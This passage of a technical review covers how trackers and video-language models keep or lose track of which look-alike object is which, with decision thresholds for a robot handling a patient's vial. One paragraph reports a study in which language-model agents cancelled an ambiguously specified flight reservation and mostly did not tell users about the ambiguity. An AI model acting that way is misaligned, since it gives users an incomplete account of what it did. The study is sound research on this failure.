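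*A theoretical analysis of Bayes-optimal multi-target tracking and labelling* concludes that mixed labelling is inherent in the problem, whatever method one uses, so the two peaks are not a fault of the tracker. Blom and Bloem (2011), in *Optimal Decomposed Particle Filtering of Two Closely Spaced Gaussian Targets*, also note that an exact calculation produces the mixture, while the standard particle filter tends to lose it.

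### How a particle filter loses a peak

A *particle filter* represents the posterior by a large number of samples, called particles. For the vials, each particle is one guess at both labelled positions, such as "patient's vial at 8.1, look-alike at 10.9". The share of particles near a peak is the filter's estimate of that peak's probability. *An Overview of Particle Methods for Random Finite Set Models* (Ristic, Beard and Fantacci, 2016) describes the usual cycle. The filter moves each particle using a motion model with some random variation, then weights it by how well it fits the new sightings. It then *resamples*, drawing a new set of particles at random from the old ones, with heavier particles more likely to be drawn. Without this step, almost all the weight would end up on a few particles. But resampling also reduces the variety of particles, because it copies some and drops others.

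The sightings are unlabeled, so a particle at (8, 11) fits them as well as one at (11, 8). Resampling leaves the share of particles at each peak unchanged on average, but any single draw can shift it by chance. With four equally weighted particles, two at each peak, there is a 1 in 8 chance that all four draws come from the same peak. The other matching is then permanently lost, because the vials are too far apart for random motion to move a particle between peaks. If both peaks keep particles, the next draw starts from the shifted shares.

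Let *p* be the share at one peak and *N* the number of particles, all with equal weights. Each resampling changes *p* by a random amount with mean zero and variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Geneticists use the same model, called random drift, for a gene variant that neither helps nor harms its carriers. If *N* is large, the average number of steps *T*(*p*) until one peak is empty approximately satisfies

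$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2N}\,T''(p) = -1, \qquad T(0)=T(1)=0$$

which gives

$$T(p) = -2N\,\big[\,p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

From an even split this is 2*N* ln 2, or about 1.4*N* steps. (For four particles it gives 5.5 steps, when the exact average is 4.6.) The filter's probability drifts away from one half long before then:

| Particles | Average steps until one peak is empty | Time at ten resamplings per second | Typical error in the probability after ten seconds |
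|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 139 | 14 seconds | 40 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1,386 | 2.3 minutes | 15 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 13,863 | 23 minutes | 5 percentage points |

Unequal weights speed up the loss. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), which applies particle filters to language models, gives an example with four particles whose weights are 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The chance that all four draws pick the first particle is 0.96<sup>4</sup>, or about 85 percent. Resampling less often slows the loss, and *Fighting Sample Degeneracy and Impoverishment in Particle Filters* (2013) describes filters that resample only when the weights are uneven enough.

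Under random drift, a peak's chance of being the one that survives equals its starting share. If two peaks start with equal shares, the filter ends up certain of the wrong one half the time. If the uncrossed matching starts with a probability of 0.65, as in the earlier example, the filter settles on it 65 percent of the time and on the crossed matching 35 percent of the time. Its final answer is then right about 55 percent of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), while always picking the likelier matching would be right 65 percent of the time.

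### How pruning has the same effect

Multiple hypothesis tracking involves no random draws, but it can lose a matching when it deletes the less probable histories of which object was where. Suppose the tracker has the uncrossed history at 0.65 and the crossed one at 0.35. A reflection then appears near a third vial, and the tracker has two explanations for it, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. This has nothing to do with the first two vials, but it splits each history in two:

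| History | Probability |
|---|---|
| Uncrossed, first explanation | 0.39 |
| Uncrossed, second explanation | 0.26 |
| Crossed, first explanation | 0.21 |
| Crossed, second explanation | 0.14 |

A tracker with room for two histories keeps the two most probable, both uncrossed. After rescaling, it assigns a probability of 1 to the patient's label being right. With room for three, that probability rises from 0.65 to 0.76, and a second reflection of the same kind raises it to 1. If unrelated doubts keep arising, more room only delays the rise to 1.

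A tracker can avoid growing too sure by merging histories that imply the same present state instead of deleting the least likely ones. In simulations by García-Fernández and colleagues, a joining algorithm kept an average of one component before the objects met and two after they separated, which is enough to represent both matchings.

### A convenience or an error

In *Mixed labelling in multitarget particle filtering*, Boers, Sviestins and Driessen (2010) treated the loss of a peak as helpful. They wrote that mixed labelling would otherwise be "prohibitive" for extracting tracks, and used Markov chain theory to show that it is "inherently self-resolving". How quickly it resolves depends on the number of particles and resampling steps.

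Losing one peak is convenient when a tracker reports the average position over all particles, as many do. Two equal peaks then put both vials at 9.5, the same coalescence as in JPDA. Once one peak is empty, the averages move to 8 and 11. In a simulation by Blom and Bloem, two objects flew toward each other, stopped 100 metres apart for a while and flew back. A standard filter with 10,000 particles merged the tracks and then slowly let them separate. With a filter designed to keep both peaks, the averaged tracks stayed merged to the end. The standard filter's output looked better only because the filter was losing information about how uncertain it was which object was which.

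Aoki, Boers and colleagues (2012) reached the opposite conclusion about self-resolving in *The Rao-Blackwellized marginal M-SMC filter for Bayesian multi-target tracking and labelling*. They write that it causes both particle filters and multiple hypothesis trackers to "severely" underestimate the probability of a labelling error. Boers worked on both papers, and they describe the same process. The first is concerned with whether the tracker can display separate tracks, and the second with whether the labels on those tracks can be trusted. The second concern is harder to dismiss, because there are other ways to separate the tracks. For example, a tracker can average the positions within each matching and report both results with their probabilities. If a robot has a goal about one vial, wrongly assigning a probability of 1 to a matching also removes any reason to check the serial number.

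### Keeping both matchings

*A Particle Multi-Target Tracker for Superpositional Measurements using Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2015) notes that storing each particle's complete history, not just its current positions, would solve mixed labelling in principle, but takes a lot of computing because the filter has to recompute every history.

Blom and Bloem instead let a single particle represent both matchings. They split the posterior into a symmetric part, which gives equal probability to each arrangement and its swapped version, and a remainder. In the example with peaks of 0.7 and 0.3, the symmetric part totals 0.6, with 0.3 at each peak, and the remaining 0.4 is all at (8, 11). Each particle has a weight for each part. The symmetric part's weight applies equally to the particle's positions and to those positions with the labels swapped, so resampling cannot remove one and keep the other.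 The probability that the tracks have swapped is half the symmetric part, or 0.3.

With 100 particles and a rule that kept the reported tracks as continuous as possible, this filter had smaller position errors than the standard filter with 10,000 particles. Blom and Bloem show the filter's estimated swap probabilities but do not compare them with how often the tracks actually swapped.

*Labeling uncertainty in multitarget tracking* (Aoki, Mandal and colleagues, 2016) separates labelling from tracking. It starts with a tracker that has no labels and adds a procedure that calculates the probability of each labelling. The particles represent only where the objects are, so resampling them cannot eliminate a possible labelling. In simulations with two objects, this performed much better than the ordinary method of putting labels in the particles. An earlier version, in *A Bayesian solution to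 multi-target tracking problems with mixed labelling* (2014), had a similar advantage over a standard particle filter.

The drawback of Aoki and colleagues' method is its computing time. Leon, Driessen and Yarovoy (2021), in *Data-association-free Characterization of Labeling Uncertainty*, put this time in proportion to *N*²(*t*!)², where *N* is the number of particles and *t* is the number of objects. With 10,000 particles, this expression equals 400 million for two objects and 3.6 billion for three, and Leon and colleagues consider the computing time prohibitive for more than two. Georgescu, Willett and colleagues (2012), in *Two linear complexity particle filters capable of maintaining target label probabilities*, had already found two methods whose computing time grows only in proportion to *N*. Both gave correct label probabilities in simulations, but these also had only two objects.

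### A wrong label on an unbroken track

A tracker may be able to follow each object perfectly even after the correct labelling probability has fallen to 0.5. García-Fernández and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the probability that a track stays on the same object throughout some period, whichever object that is. In their simulation with identical positions, the two objects were well apart again by step 60. From then on, the correct labelling probability stayed at 0.5, while the probability that each track stayed on one object from step to step was 1.

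The labels that best keep a tracker on the same objects can differ from the labels most likely to be correct. In the four steps just after the objects separated, a tracker that labelled each new estimate to keep the tracks continuous averaged 0.71 for staying on the same objects. One that maximised the probability of correct labels scored 0.48, and the usual rule in multiple hypothesis tracking scored 0.37. But when the objects had stayed 6 metres apart, so that some information about their identities survived, the continuity rule did not give the highest probability of correct labels.

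The two measures suit goals bound at different times, though García-Fernández and colleagues do not apply them to goals. If the nurse pointed out the vial before the encounter, the robot needs the correct labelling probability. If the robot reads the serial number afterwards and binds the goal again, it needs only the probability that the track has stayed on the same vial since then.

### Odd and even crossings

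Some radar trackers work directly with raw power readings, because a detector that reports only strong signals would miss faint objects. These trackers have no separate sightings, so they can't compare the probabilities of different pairings of sightings with tracks. In *Efficient characterization of labeling uncertainty in closely-spaced targets tracking* (2016), Leon, Driessen and Mandal proposed modeling whether the objects have crossed. In a 2021 paper, Leon and colleagues extended the idea to more objects and dimensions as the *Cross Modeling Tracker*.

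Suppose two vials move along a line and the patient's vial starts farther from the sensor. It is still the farther one after an even number of crossings and the nearer one after an odd number. The tracker does not need the number or times of the crossings. It runs an ordinary particle filter and sorts the particles into two groups by which label is farther away. Each group's total weight is the probability of that assignment of labels to vials, and the average within the group gives the positions. The tracks do not merge because the tracker never averages across groups.

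For three objects on a line there are six possible orders. The tracker updates each particle's order at every step by checking which pairs have crossed. A pair has crossed if the particle's new positions would be closer to its old ones with the two labels exchanged:

$$\lVert x_k - x_{k-1}\rVert > \lVert \Pi x_k - x_{k-1}\rVert$$

Here *x<sub>k</sub>* lists the two objects' positions at step *k*, and Π swaps them. In two dimensions, this test left both matchings mixed in each group, and the tracks merged again. Leon and colleagues replaced it with a test of whether the object that was farther from the origin is now nearer.

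In a simulation with two objects on a line and 10,000 particles, the labels were certain for the first four seconds. Confidence in them then fell to about 0.5 while the objects were close, and stayed there after they separated. With three objects, each of the six matchings ended with a probability of about 1/6. These results closely matched reference values that Leon and colleagues calculated by going through the pairings explicitly. Two-object tests in two and three dimensions also matched.

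The method has two weaknesses that these tests do not expose. First, in two and three dimensions, it groups particles only by their distance from the origin. If two objects are equally far from the origin in different directions, small position errors decide which group a particle joins, so both matchings can end up in the same group. Second, the tracker still resamples at every step, so it measures the uncertainty left in the particles but does not prevent resampling from reducing it. With 10,000 equally weighted particles, the drift formula gives a typical change in probability of only 3.5 percentage points over the roughly 50 steps of the two-object simulation. The reference calculation also resamples a single set of particles, so it would drift too. Leon and colleagues acknowledge that particle filters cannot represent several peaks for long, and suggest using a better method to generate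 new particles. Their method also requires a known, constant number of objects.

### Trackers that give up on identity

Some particle filters remove mixed labelling on purpose. *A track-before-detect labelled multi-Bernoulli particle filter with label switching* (2016) exchanges labels within particles. This improved its estimates most after objects had been close together for some time. Leon and colleagues point out that the filter gains this accuracy by losing information about the labels.

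Jabbar and Popov (2026), in *Multi-Target Tracking of Cooperating Swarms by an Ensemble Gaussian Mixture Filter*, do something similar for swarms of 6 and 24 simulated agents that influence each other's motion. At every step, their filter relabels each particle to match the average position for each label as closely as possible. Their model treats all labels as interchangeable, and their score, OSPA, does not depend on labels, so relabelling does not worsen it. They compare the filter with one that keeps 32 hypotheses, though even six agents have 720 possible matchings. Relabelling is reasonable for a goal such as keeping every drone out of a restricted area. For a goal about one particular drone, the agreement among the particles would look like confidence in its identity, even though the relabelling produced it.

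## How video models follow look-alike objects

Unlike the trackers described so far, a video-language model keeps no explicit list of tracks and labels. It takes a sample of frames and a written question and produces a written answer, so any tracking happens in its internal calculations. Suppose someone asks where the patient's vial, which has a blue cap, is at the end of a video. The model can follow the vial from frame to frame, or it can look for a blue cap in the last frame. If only one vial has a blue cap, both methods give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. If another vial with a blue cap is on the same tray, a model that relies on the last frame has to guess.

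### Winning a shell game without tracking

In a shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and moves the cups around. The Perception Test, a benchmark of real videos, includes such games, and in March 2026 Liu and Lee checked how many of them require tracking. They removed clips that could be answered without it, because the cups were transparent or looked different from each other or, in two clips, because someone lifted the cups at the end. This left 107 of the 189 shell-game clips in the test set. Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored 80 percent on the full dataset but only 36 percent on these 107. On the 65 clips with three cups and at least one swap, it scored 31 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

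The 80 percent cannot be an average over the 189 clips with one question each, because the model would have averaged only 64 percent even if it had got all 82 of the removed clips right. The higher score must therefore include other, easier questions, so removing shortcuts explains only part of the drop. The 31 percent does not depend on this comparison: the model got 20 of 65 games right, about as many as it would have by guessing.

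### Identical cups and cards

Liu and Lee then built VET-Bench from computer-generated videos in which appearance doesn't help identify the target. In 50 videos, a ball is under one of three identical cups. In another 50, the Queen of Hearts is one of three cards that turn face down. Five swaps follow, each between two of the three objects, and the model must identify the target's final position as left, middle or right. At a sufficient frame rate, the movements satisfy the half-separation condition, so a correct answer is always possible. Liu and Lee describe the games as easy for people.

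Every existing model tested scored close to one third, the average score from guessing. With 50 videos per game, guessing scores between about 20 and 46 percent in 95 of 100 tests, so a model that scores 40 percent has not shown that it can track objects.

Without swaps, most models scored nearly perfectly, because the opening frames show where the ball is and it never moves. A single swap lowered scores substantially, and with more swaps scores soon fell to chance. Scores also fell as the number of objects rose from two to four, in line with the odds of guessing correctly. With two cups, the ball's position depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, but the models still did no better than chance.

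Some models gave an answer with no explanation. Others, such as Kimi-K2.5, described the shuffle only in general terms. It wrote that the cups "return to their original positions". Gemini-3-Pro listed the swaps one by one and updated the ball's position after each, but many of the swaps it listed were wrong. On videos with no swaps, it was nearly perfect when asked where the ball was at the start, but it listed swaps that hadn't happened when asked where the ball was at the end.

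Liu and Lee conclude that the reasoning was sound but the perception of motion was not. Gemini-2.5-Pro stayed near chance on VET-Bench but scored 56 percent on another benchmark, VideoReasonBench, where arrows drawn on the frames mark each swap. Cohen and Mooney, in *MET-Bench*, had also found a large gap between tracking from text and from images, but they attribute it to weak visual reasoning. Their shell games show each swap in a separate image, so a model can fail at them without misjudging any motion.

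### Why a long shuffle takes many steps

Liu and Lee also asked whether the design of these models limits what they can learn. Most of the models are *transformers*, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, each working on all parts of the input at once. But in a shuffle, the effect of each swap depends on the swaps before it.

Their theorem concerns videos of *k* identical objects that satisfy the half-separation condition. For any fixed *k* of five or more, deciding whether every object ends up where it started is *NC¹-complete*. This means the problem is in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class.

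Liu and Lee show that the task belongs to NC¹ by combining the rearrangements between consecutive frames in pairs. A circuit combines the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so 1,024 of them take ten rounds.

The proof that the video task is as hard as any problem in NC¹ starts from a problem already known to be NC¹-complete. That problem is to decide whether a list of swaps between neighbours in a row of five leaves the row in its original order. Each swap becomes a short clip in which two neighbouring objects trade places, one passing above the other, and joining the clips makes the video. Any method that solves the video task therefore also solves the swap problem.

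Finding a single ball among five cups is just as hard, although this case is not part of the theorem. If a network could find the ball from any starting cup, running it once for each of the five would show whether every cup had returned to its place.

Earlier research showed that a transformer of fixed depth that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of rounds, whose gates can count their inputs. If TC⁰ is smaller than another class, NC¹, no amount of training will let such a transformer track five identical objects through shuffles of every length. Researchers widely conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller, but *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), which examines when transformers can do without written reasoning, still treated this as an assumption in September.

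The theorem does not explain the failures on VET-Bench, where the videos have three objects and five swaps. For two objects, a network only has to determine whether the number of swaps is odd or even. For three or four, the calculation breaks down into a few similar counting tasks, which are within TC⁰. Five swaps of three objects can also happen in only 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 ways, few enough for a network to memorise. The limit applies only as videos get longer, and it disappears if the objects look different, because a network can then find the target in the last frame without the earlier ones.

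A network may struggle to learn a solution even if it can represent it. Liu and Lee trained a small model on 500 cup videos, giving it only the correct final answers. After 60 passes through the videos, it still did no better than chance. Liu and Lee compare this to the odd-or-even problem, which transformers can represent but rarely learn from final answers alone.

### Writing the positions down

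A model runs through all its layers again for each new piece of text, so it can get around the limit on its depth by writing out intermediate results. Liu and Lee applied this to Molmo2, an open model that can list an object's coordinates at half-second intervals but does not do so when it answers questions. They trained it on 300 artificial, text-only examples to write the target's trajectory first and then read the answer from the last coordinates. They call this method *spatiotemporal grounded chain-of-thought*. The training took three minutes on one graphics processor and raised the model's score on VET-Bench from near chance to 91 percent.

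Its remaining errors mostly happen when the written trajectory jumps from one cup to an identical one. In one example, the cup's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, changes from 292 to 765 in half a second. These jumps are easier to detect than the identity swaps described earlier, where both tracks remained smooth. A gate like those in ordinary trackers could reject them.

However, the trained model did not do well on real video. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the 107 filtered games from the Perception Test, and it scored 33 percent. The paper also tested open models from eight families, which all scored between 22 and 40 percent on both VET-Bench games. By then, some closed models did much better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94 percent on the cup game, 96 percent on the card game and 68 percent on the real games. Its successor, GPT-6.1,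 scored 100 percent on both VET-Bench games and 92.5 percent on the real games.

These two models reason in text before they answer. GPT-5.5 used an average of 2,740 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per real cup game, while GPT-6.1 used 125. The test videos were public before OpenAI trained GPT-6.1, so Yang and colleagues checked whether it had memorised the answers. They mirrored the real videos left to right, which changes many of the correct answers. GPT-6.1's score fell from 92.2 to 91.3 percent on the 103 games that could be compared. It also solved all 56 card games in a set of new, unpublished videos.

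### Leaving the tracking to a tracker

Yang and colleagues' method, *Track, Then Bind*, combines an existing video-language model with a separate tracker and needs no training. The language model reads the question and lists the target, how to recognise it, and any objects that could hide it or be confused with it. It then draws boxes around the target and these objects in a few frames. The tracker, SAM2.1, follows each of them through the whole video and gives each track a number.

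Next, the software looks for a moment when the target is identifiable, such as while the queen is face up or just before the ball disappears. The model receives a short clip from around that moment, with the track numbers drawn on it, and identifies the target's track by answering one question, for example which numbered cup the ball is under right after someone hides it. If the software finds no such moment, the model answers the same question from a clip of the whole video. The software then describes the tracks' final positions in words, and the model answers the original question from this text without receiving the video again.

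The table gives each model's score in percent, first alone and then with this method:

| Model | VET-Bench cups | VET-Bench cards | Real cup games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28 → 100 | 28 → 100 | 33.6 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32 → 100 | 38 → 100 | 35.5 → 52.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36 → 100 | 28 → 100 | 36.4 → 48.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 32 → 48 | 32 → 32 | 43.0 → 35.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 → 100 | 96 → 100 | 68.2 → 61.7 |
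| GPT-6.1 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 92.5 → 71.0 |

InternVL3.5 failed at the card games because its lists left out the face-down cards, so the tracker had nothing to follow. With lists made by Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5 solved 98 percent of the games.

Yang and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time while keeping the tracks the same. When they asked the smaller Qwen model where the target was at the end of the clip, instead of right after someone hid it, its score fell to 28 percent on the cups and 36 percent on the cards. When they gave it the correct text about the tracks but also showed it the shuffled video again, its score on the cups fell from 100 to 38 percent. The larger model's score fell to 76 percent. The text already implied where the ball was, but the models often relied on the video. A robot could fail in the same way if its controller rechecked the camera image after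 the tracker had correctly located the patient's vial.

Taking a majority vote over 12 to 16 answers to the original question did not help. Both Qwen models stayed at 28 to 32 percent on VET-Bench, because no frame after the shuffle shows where the target is. In a development test on 56 card videos, the tracking method got all of them right at 30 frames per second but only 21 at 10 frames per second, as expected if quick crossings break the half-separation condition.

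On the real games, 38 of the smaller Qwen model's 52 errors involved binding or tracking. Yang and colleagues found that in these cases, either the model had named the wrong cup at the start, or the tracker had lost one of the other cups, so that counting from the left gave the wrong position. The target's track had never moved to another cup. Another seven errors came from misjudging whether the person moving the cups faced the camera, which reverses left and right.

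The method lowered GPT-6.1's score on the real games from 92.5 to 71 percent, and 26 of its 31 errors there came from incorrect binding or tracking. Hiding the video during the last step prevents a weak model from overriding a correct track, but it also leaves a strong model with no way to detect a wrong one.

### Carrying the position forward inside the model

Five swaps are few, and Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, tested longer games in November. They used cup videos with 16 swaps and shell games of 50 swaps, the latter in Cohen and Mooney's format. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned in text first, while the other two models in the table answered with a single token:

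| Model | Cups, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Shells, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 84% | 78% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the games | 100% | 37% | 38% |
| The same model with recurrence | 100% | 91% | 99% |

So written reasoning doesn't guarantee success on long games, and it isn't necessary for short ones, since the small Qwen model solved them without writing anything. Liu and Lee's training had failed with final answers alone, but Ye and colleagues trained their models to give the ball's position after every quarter-second of cup video as well as the final answer. When they left out the intermediate positions, even the recurrent model did no better than chance.

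To see why the ordinary model failed on longer games, they trained simple classifiers to read the ball's position from each layer's output. For about every two swaps added, the classifiers could first read the position one attention layer deeper. (In an attention layer, one part of the input can draw on any earlier part.) The model has eight attention layers, and after about ten swaps there was no deeper one left. Combining swaps in pairs, as in the proof above, would in principle cover 256 swaps in eight rounds, but the model had not learned to do that.

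An ordinary attention layer processes later frames using its inputs from earlier frames. Ye and colleagues' remedy, *RecurrentVLM*, instead uses the layer's outputs for those earlier frames, which can already include the ball's updated position. Each update can then build on the last without using up another layer. After training on shell games of at most 30 swaps, the model scored 84 percent on games of 100 swaps.

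The model also keeps its record of the ball in a specific place. Ye and colleagues ran the model on two games and, midway through the first, replaced its stored state with the state from the second. In 98 percent of cases, the model's later answers followed the ball from the second game. Through further tests, they found the record in the fourth attention layer, mostly in what that layer had stored for the latest frames. The record plays the same role as a track in an ordinary tracker.

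After training on the general Perception Test, the recurrent model was 1.8 points less accurate overall than the ordinary one. It was 5.8 points better on "adversarial action" questions, one of several types about the state after an action, but 7.7 points worse on questions about the order of events. A robot that revises old matches, as multiple hypothesis tracking does, would need the earlier details that this design tends to lose.

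### Objects in everyday videos

Shell games test one narrow skill, while *TOC-Bench* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests several, using questions about objects that disappear, return, change or interact in real videos. The researchers discarded questions that a model could answer from the text alone, a single frame or shuffled frames. This removed 61 percent of the 45,527 candidates, and sampling and manual checks reduced the rest to 2,323 questions about 1,951 videos. People answered 89 percent correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 47 percent. GPT-5.5 was especially weak at counting events (18 percent) and putting them in order (25 percent).

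In Yang and colleagues' tests on about four fifths of these questions, GPT-6.1 scored 52.5 percent. When they used their tracker to add a written timeline of when each object was visible, GPT-6.1's score rose to 57.7 percent and the scores of open models rose by 9 to 18 points. These gains come from better information about events and involve almost no binding.

Only one small category directly tests whether a model can tell if an object that reappears is the same one as before. GPT-5.5 scored 91 percent on it, but several much weaker models scored 100 percent, and a model that saw only one frame scored 87 percent. A single frame cannot show whether an object has left and returned, so most questions in this category probably have the same correct answer. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can tell a returning object from a look-alike.

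## Acting when it is unclear which object is which

Papers on tracking usually only cover how to estimate the probability that a label is right. A robot also has to decide whether that probability is high enough for what it is about to do. It should be more certain that it has the patient's vial before emptying it into the patient's drip, which nobody can undo, than before bringing it to the bedside.

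### How sure is sure enough

Let *p* be the probability that the label is on the patient's vial. Using the right vial gains *G*, using the wrong one loses *L*, and doing nothing counts as 0. The expected payoff of acting is

$$pG-(1-p)L, \qquad\text{which is positive only if}\qquad p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 0.9. At *p* = 0.55 the expected payoff is 0.55 − 0.45 × 9 = −3.5, so the robot should leave both vials alone.

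Now suppose the robot can scan a serial number, and that the two vials are the only candidates. After the scan it knows which vial to use, wherever that vial is, and gains 1. Without the scan it can do no better than 0, so the scan is worth up to 1. Above the threshold, a scan is worth less, because the robot would probably have chosen correctly anyway:

$$G-\big[pG-(1-p)L\big]=(1-p)(G+L)$$

This is 0.5 at *p* = 0.95 and 0.1 at *p* = 0.99. If a scan carries a penalty of *c*, with *c* less than *G*, the robot should therefore act without scanning only if *p* is above 1 − *c*/(*G* + *L*). At *c* = 0.1, this threshold is 0.99. A robot that is 95 percent sure would gain on average by acting at once, but it would gain more by scanning first.

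A scanner that makes mistakes is worth less, and its value falls quickly. The next table gives the value of one scan at *p* = 0.55, for a scanner that is equally accurate on both vials:

| Accuracy of the scanner | Value of one scan |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 88% | 0 |

One scan from the scanner with 88 percent accuracy would not help here because neither result would raise the probability for either vial above 0.9, so the robot would do nothing either way. Several independent scans could still help.

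### When the tracker reports a guess as certain

Many trackers output only their most likely labelling, with no probability attached. A particle filter that has lost one of its two peaks does give a probability, but it is 1. A robot that believes either tracker will calculate the wrong payoffs:

| Option | Payoff the robot expects if it believes *p* = 1 | Actual expected payoff at *p* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
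| Use the labelled vial at once | 1 | −3.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Scan first, at a cost of 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Given the number it has, the robot correctly calculates that scanning would leave it 0.1 worse off than acting at once. In fact, acting at once leaves it 4.4 worse off on average than scanning.

Milder overconfidence does harm only if it changes the decision. In the earlier example, belief propagation raised a probability from 0.65 to 0.77, but both are below the 0.9 threshold. The same exaggeration would raise 0.85 to 0.97. A robot without a scanner would then act, with an actual expected payoff of −0.5. Leon and colleagues warned more generally in 2016 that ignoring the uncertainty about labels after objects separate may lead the user to a wrong decision.

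### Waiting, acting on both, undoing and separating

Waiting helps if information that distinguishes the vials is coming, such as from a nurse who filled one of them. Waiting is then like a scan, with delay as its drawback. More position data will not help, and further encounters between the vials make the label less reliable.

A robot can also lose the information it needs while it waits. In *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to lift whichever of three identical cups hid a red block. One version of the controller received the first camera frame and up to seven recent ones, taken a second apart. It chose a wrong cup in 1 of 20 trials when it could act immediately, but in 12 of 20 after a ten-second pause, because the frames that showed the block disappearing were no longer among the seven. A version that kept every frame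 always chose the right cup after the pause, but it failed to grasp the cup in six trials, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the time it took to process so many frames.

If the robot does the same thing to both vials, *p* no longer matters. Whether this is a good idea depends on how much harm comes from acting on the wrong vial. If the goal is to keep the patient's vial cold, the robot can put both in the refrigerator. Emptying both into the drip would gain 1 and lose 9, a total of −8, which is worse than guessing.

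The threshold is lower when an act can be reversed, provided that somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose the robot puts the vial by the bed for a nurse to use. If the vial is wrong, the loss is 0.5 if the nurse notices and returns it, and 9 if the nurse doesn't notice. If the nurse notices a wrong vial with probability *d*, the expected loss from a mistake is 0.5*d* + 9(1 − *d*). The threshold is 0.33 if the nurse always notices, 0.57 at *d* = 0.9 and 0.83 at *d* = 0.5. Since a swap leaves no sign in the robot's records, the robot should tell the nurse that it is unsure.

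Software agents often act on an ambiguous request without telling the user about the ambiguity. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language-model agents to carry out requests such as cancelling the flight reservation of "Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched the name. In one test, they told 13 agents that the action was reversible and gave them a tool to undo it. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. When the search result mentioned a second match, 12 agents acted in at least some runs, and 11 of them told the user about the ambiguity in at most half of those runs.

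The robot can also prevent this uncertainty by keeping the vials apart, or by marking one while it still knows which is which. If an encounter would lower *p* from 1 to 0.65, avoiding it is worth 1 to a robot without a scanner, but only 0.1, the penalty for scanning, to a robot that can scan afterwards. If each encounter carries a 1 percent risk of a swap, *p* stays above 0.9 for 11 encounters. But after two or more encounters, a robot with a scanner should scan before using the vial, because *p* is then below 0.99.

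### Correcting a crossing later

Trackers can delay their decisions too. *ARC-SORT*, published in October 2026, first chooses the pairing of tracks and sightings with the highest total score, as simple trackers do. It then calculates how much of that score it would lose if two tracks exchanged their sightings. If *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the score for matching sighting *i* to track *j*, and the tracker has matched *i* to *j* and *k* to *l*, this margin is

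$$\Delta=(s_{ij}+s_{kl})-(s_{il}+s_{kj})$$

The score combines how much the predicted and detected outlines overlap, how well the direction of motion fits, and how similar the object looks. The two tracks count as *entangled* if the margin is below 0.2. A check like this could catch near-ties such as the one Stadler and Beyerer's tracker resolved without giving a warning.

When two tracks become entangled, the tracker saves the average appearance of each from before the crossing. In every later frame that shows both objects, it adds each track's similarity to its own saved average and subtracts its similarity to the other's. Suppose the two tracks match their own averages at 0.70 and 0.72, but each other's at 0.78 and 0.80. That frame contributes 0.70 + 0.72 − 0.78 − 0.80 = −0.16, and five such frames add up to −0.8. The tracker closes the case 30 frames after the last near-tie, a little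 over a second of broadcast video. If the total is then below −0.5, the tracker swaps the two tracks' labels. It makes at most one correction per case, and none if either track has ended. It reconsiders only this one possible swap, whereas multiple hypothesis tracking would keep many complete histories.

The correction raised HOTA, a score out of 100 for how well a tracker finds objects and keeps their labels consistent, from 80.82 to 81.82 on a test set of sports broadcasts and from 61.1 to 62.1 on one of dance videos. The number of identity switches on the sports videos also rose, from 1,238 to 1,414, because each of the 95 corrections changes two labels. This metric counts label changes as errors even when the tracker is correcting itself.

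Whether the individual corrections were right is less clear. *ARC-SORT* includes a check against the true identities on separate validation videos:

| Videos | Corrections | Right | Wrong | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 25 | 11 | 0 | 14 |
| Dance | 88 | 11 | 24 | 53 |

On the dance videos, more than two thirds of the decidable corrections were wrong, although the overall score there rose by 1.5. The paper's explanation is that dancers cross so often that comparing identities before and after a correction becomes unreliable. Even 11 right out of 11 is too few to show that a method meets a threshold of 0.9, since a method that is right only 80 percent of the time would get all 11 right about once in 12 attempts.

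The method also depends on the objects looking different. With two identical vials, each frame would add almost no evidence, so the first guess would stand. A robot could still use the entangled mark by refusing to do anything irreversible with either vial while the mark is there. *ARC-SORT* uses the mark only to correct labels, and removes it after the 30 frames even if the evidence hasn't settled which object is which. A robot would have to keep the mark until a scan identified the vials.

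### Choosing which object to identify

A tracker like this relies on whatever evidence the camera provides, but a system with a movable sensor can move it to gather more. *Decentralized Multi-Sensor Scheduling for Multi-Target Tracking and Identity Management* (Zhang and Hwang, 2019) combines one long-range sensor, which estimates where all the targets are, with several others that can recognise individual targets. Each recognising sensor selects which target in its own sector to identify next and moves to do so, aiming to minimise uncertainty about the targets' identities within the limits on its movement. These sensors exchange information only with the long-range one, so they do not have to coordinate with each other.

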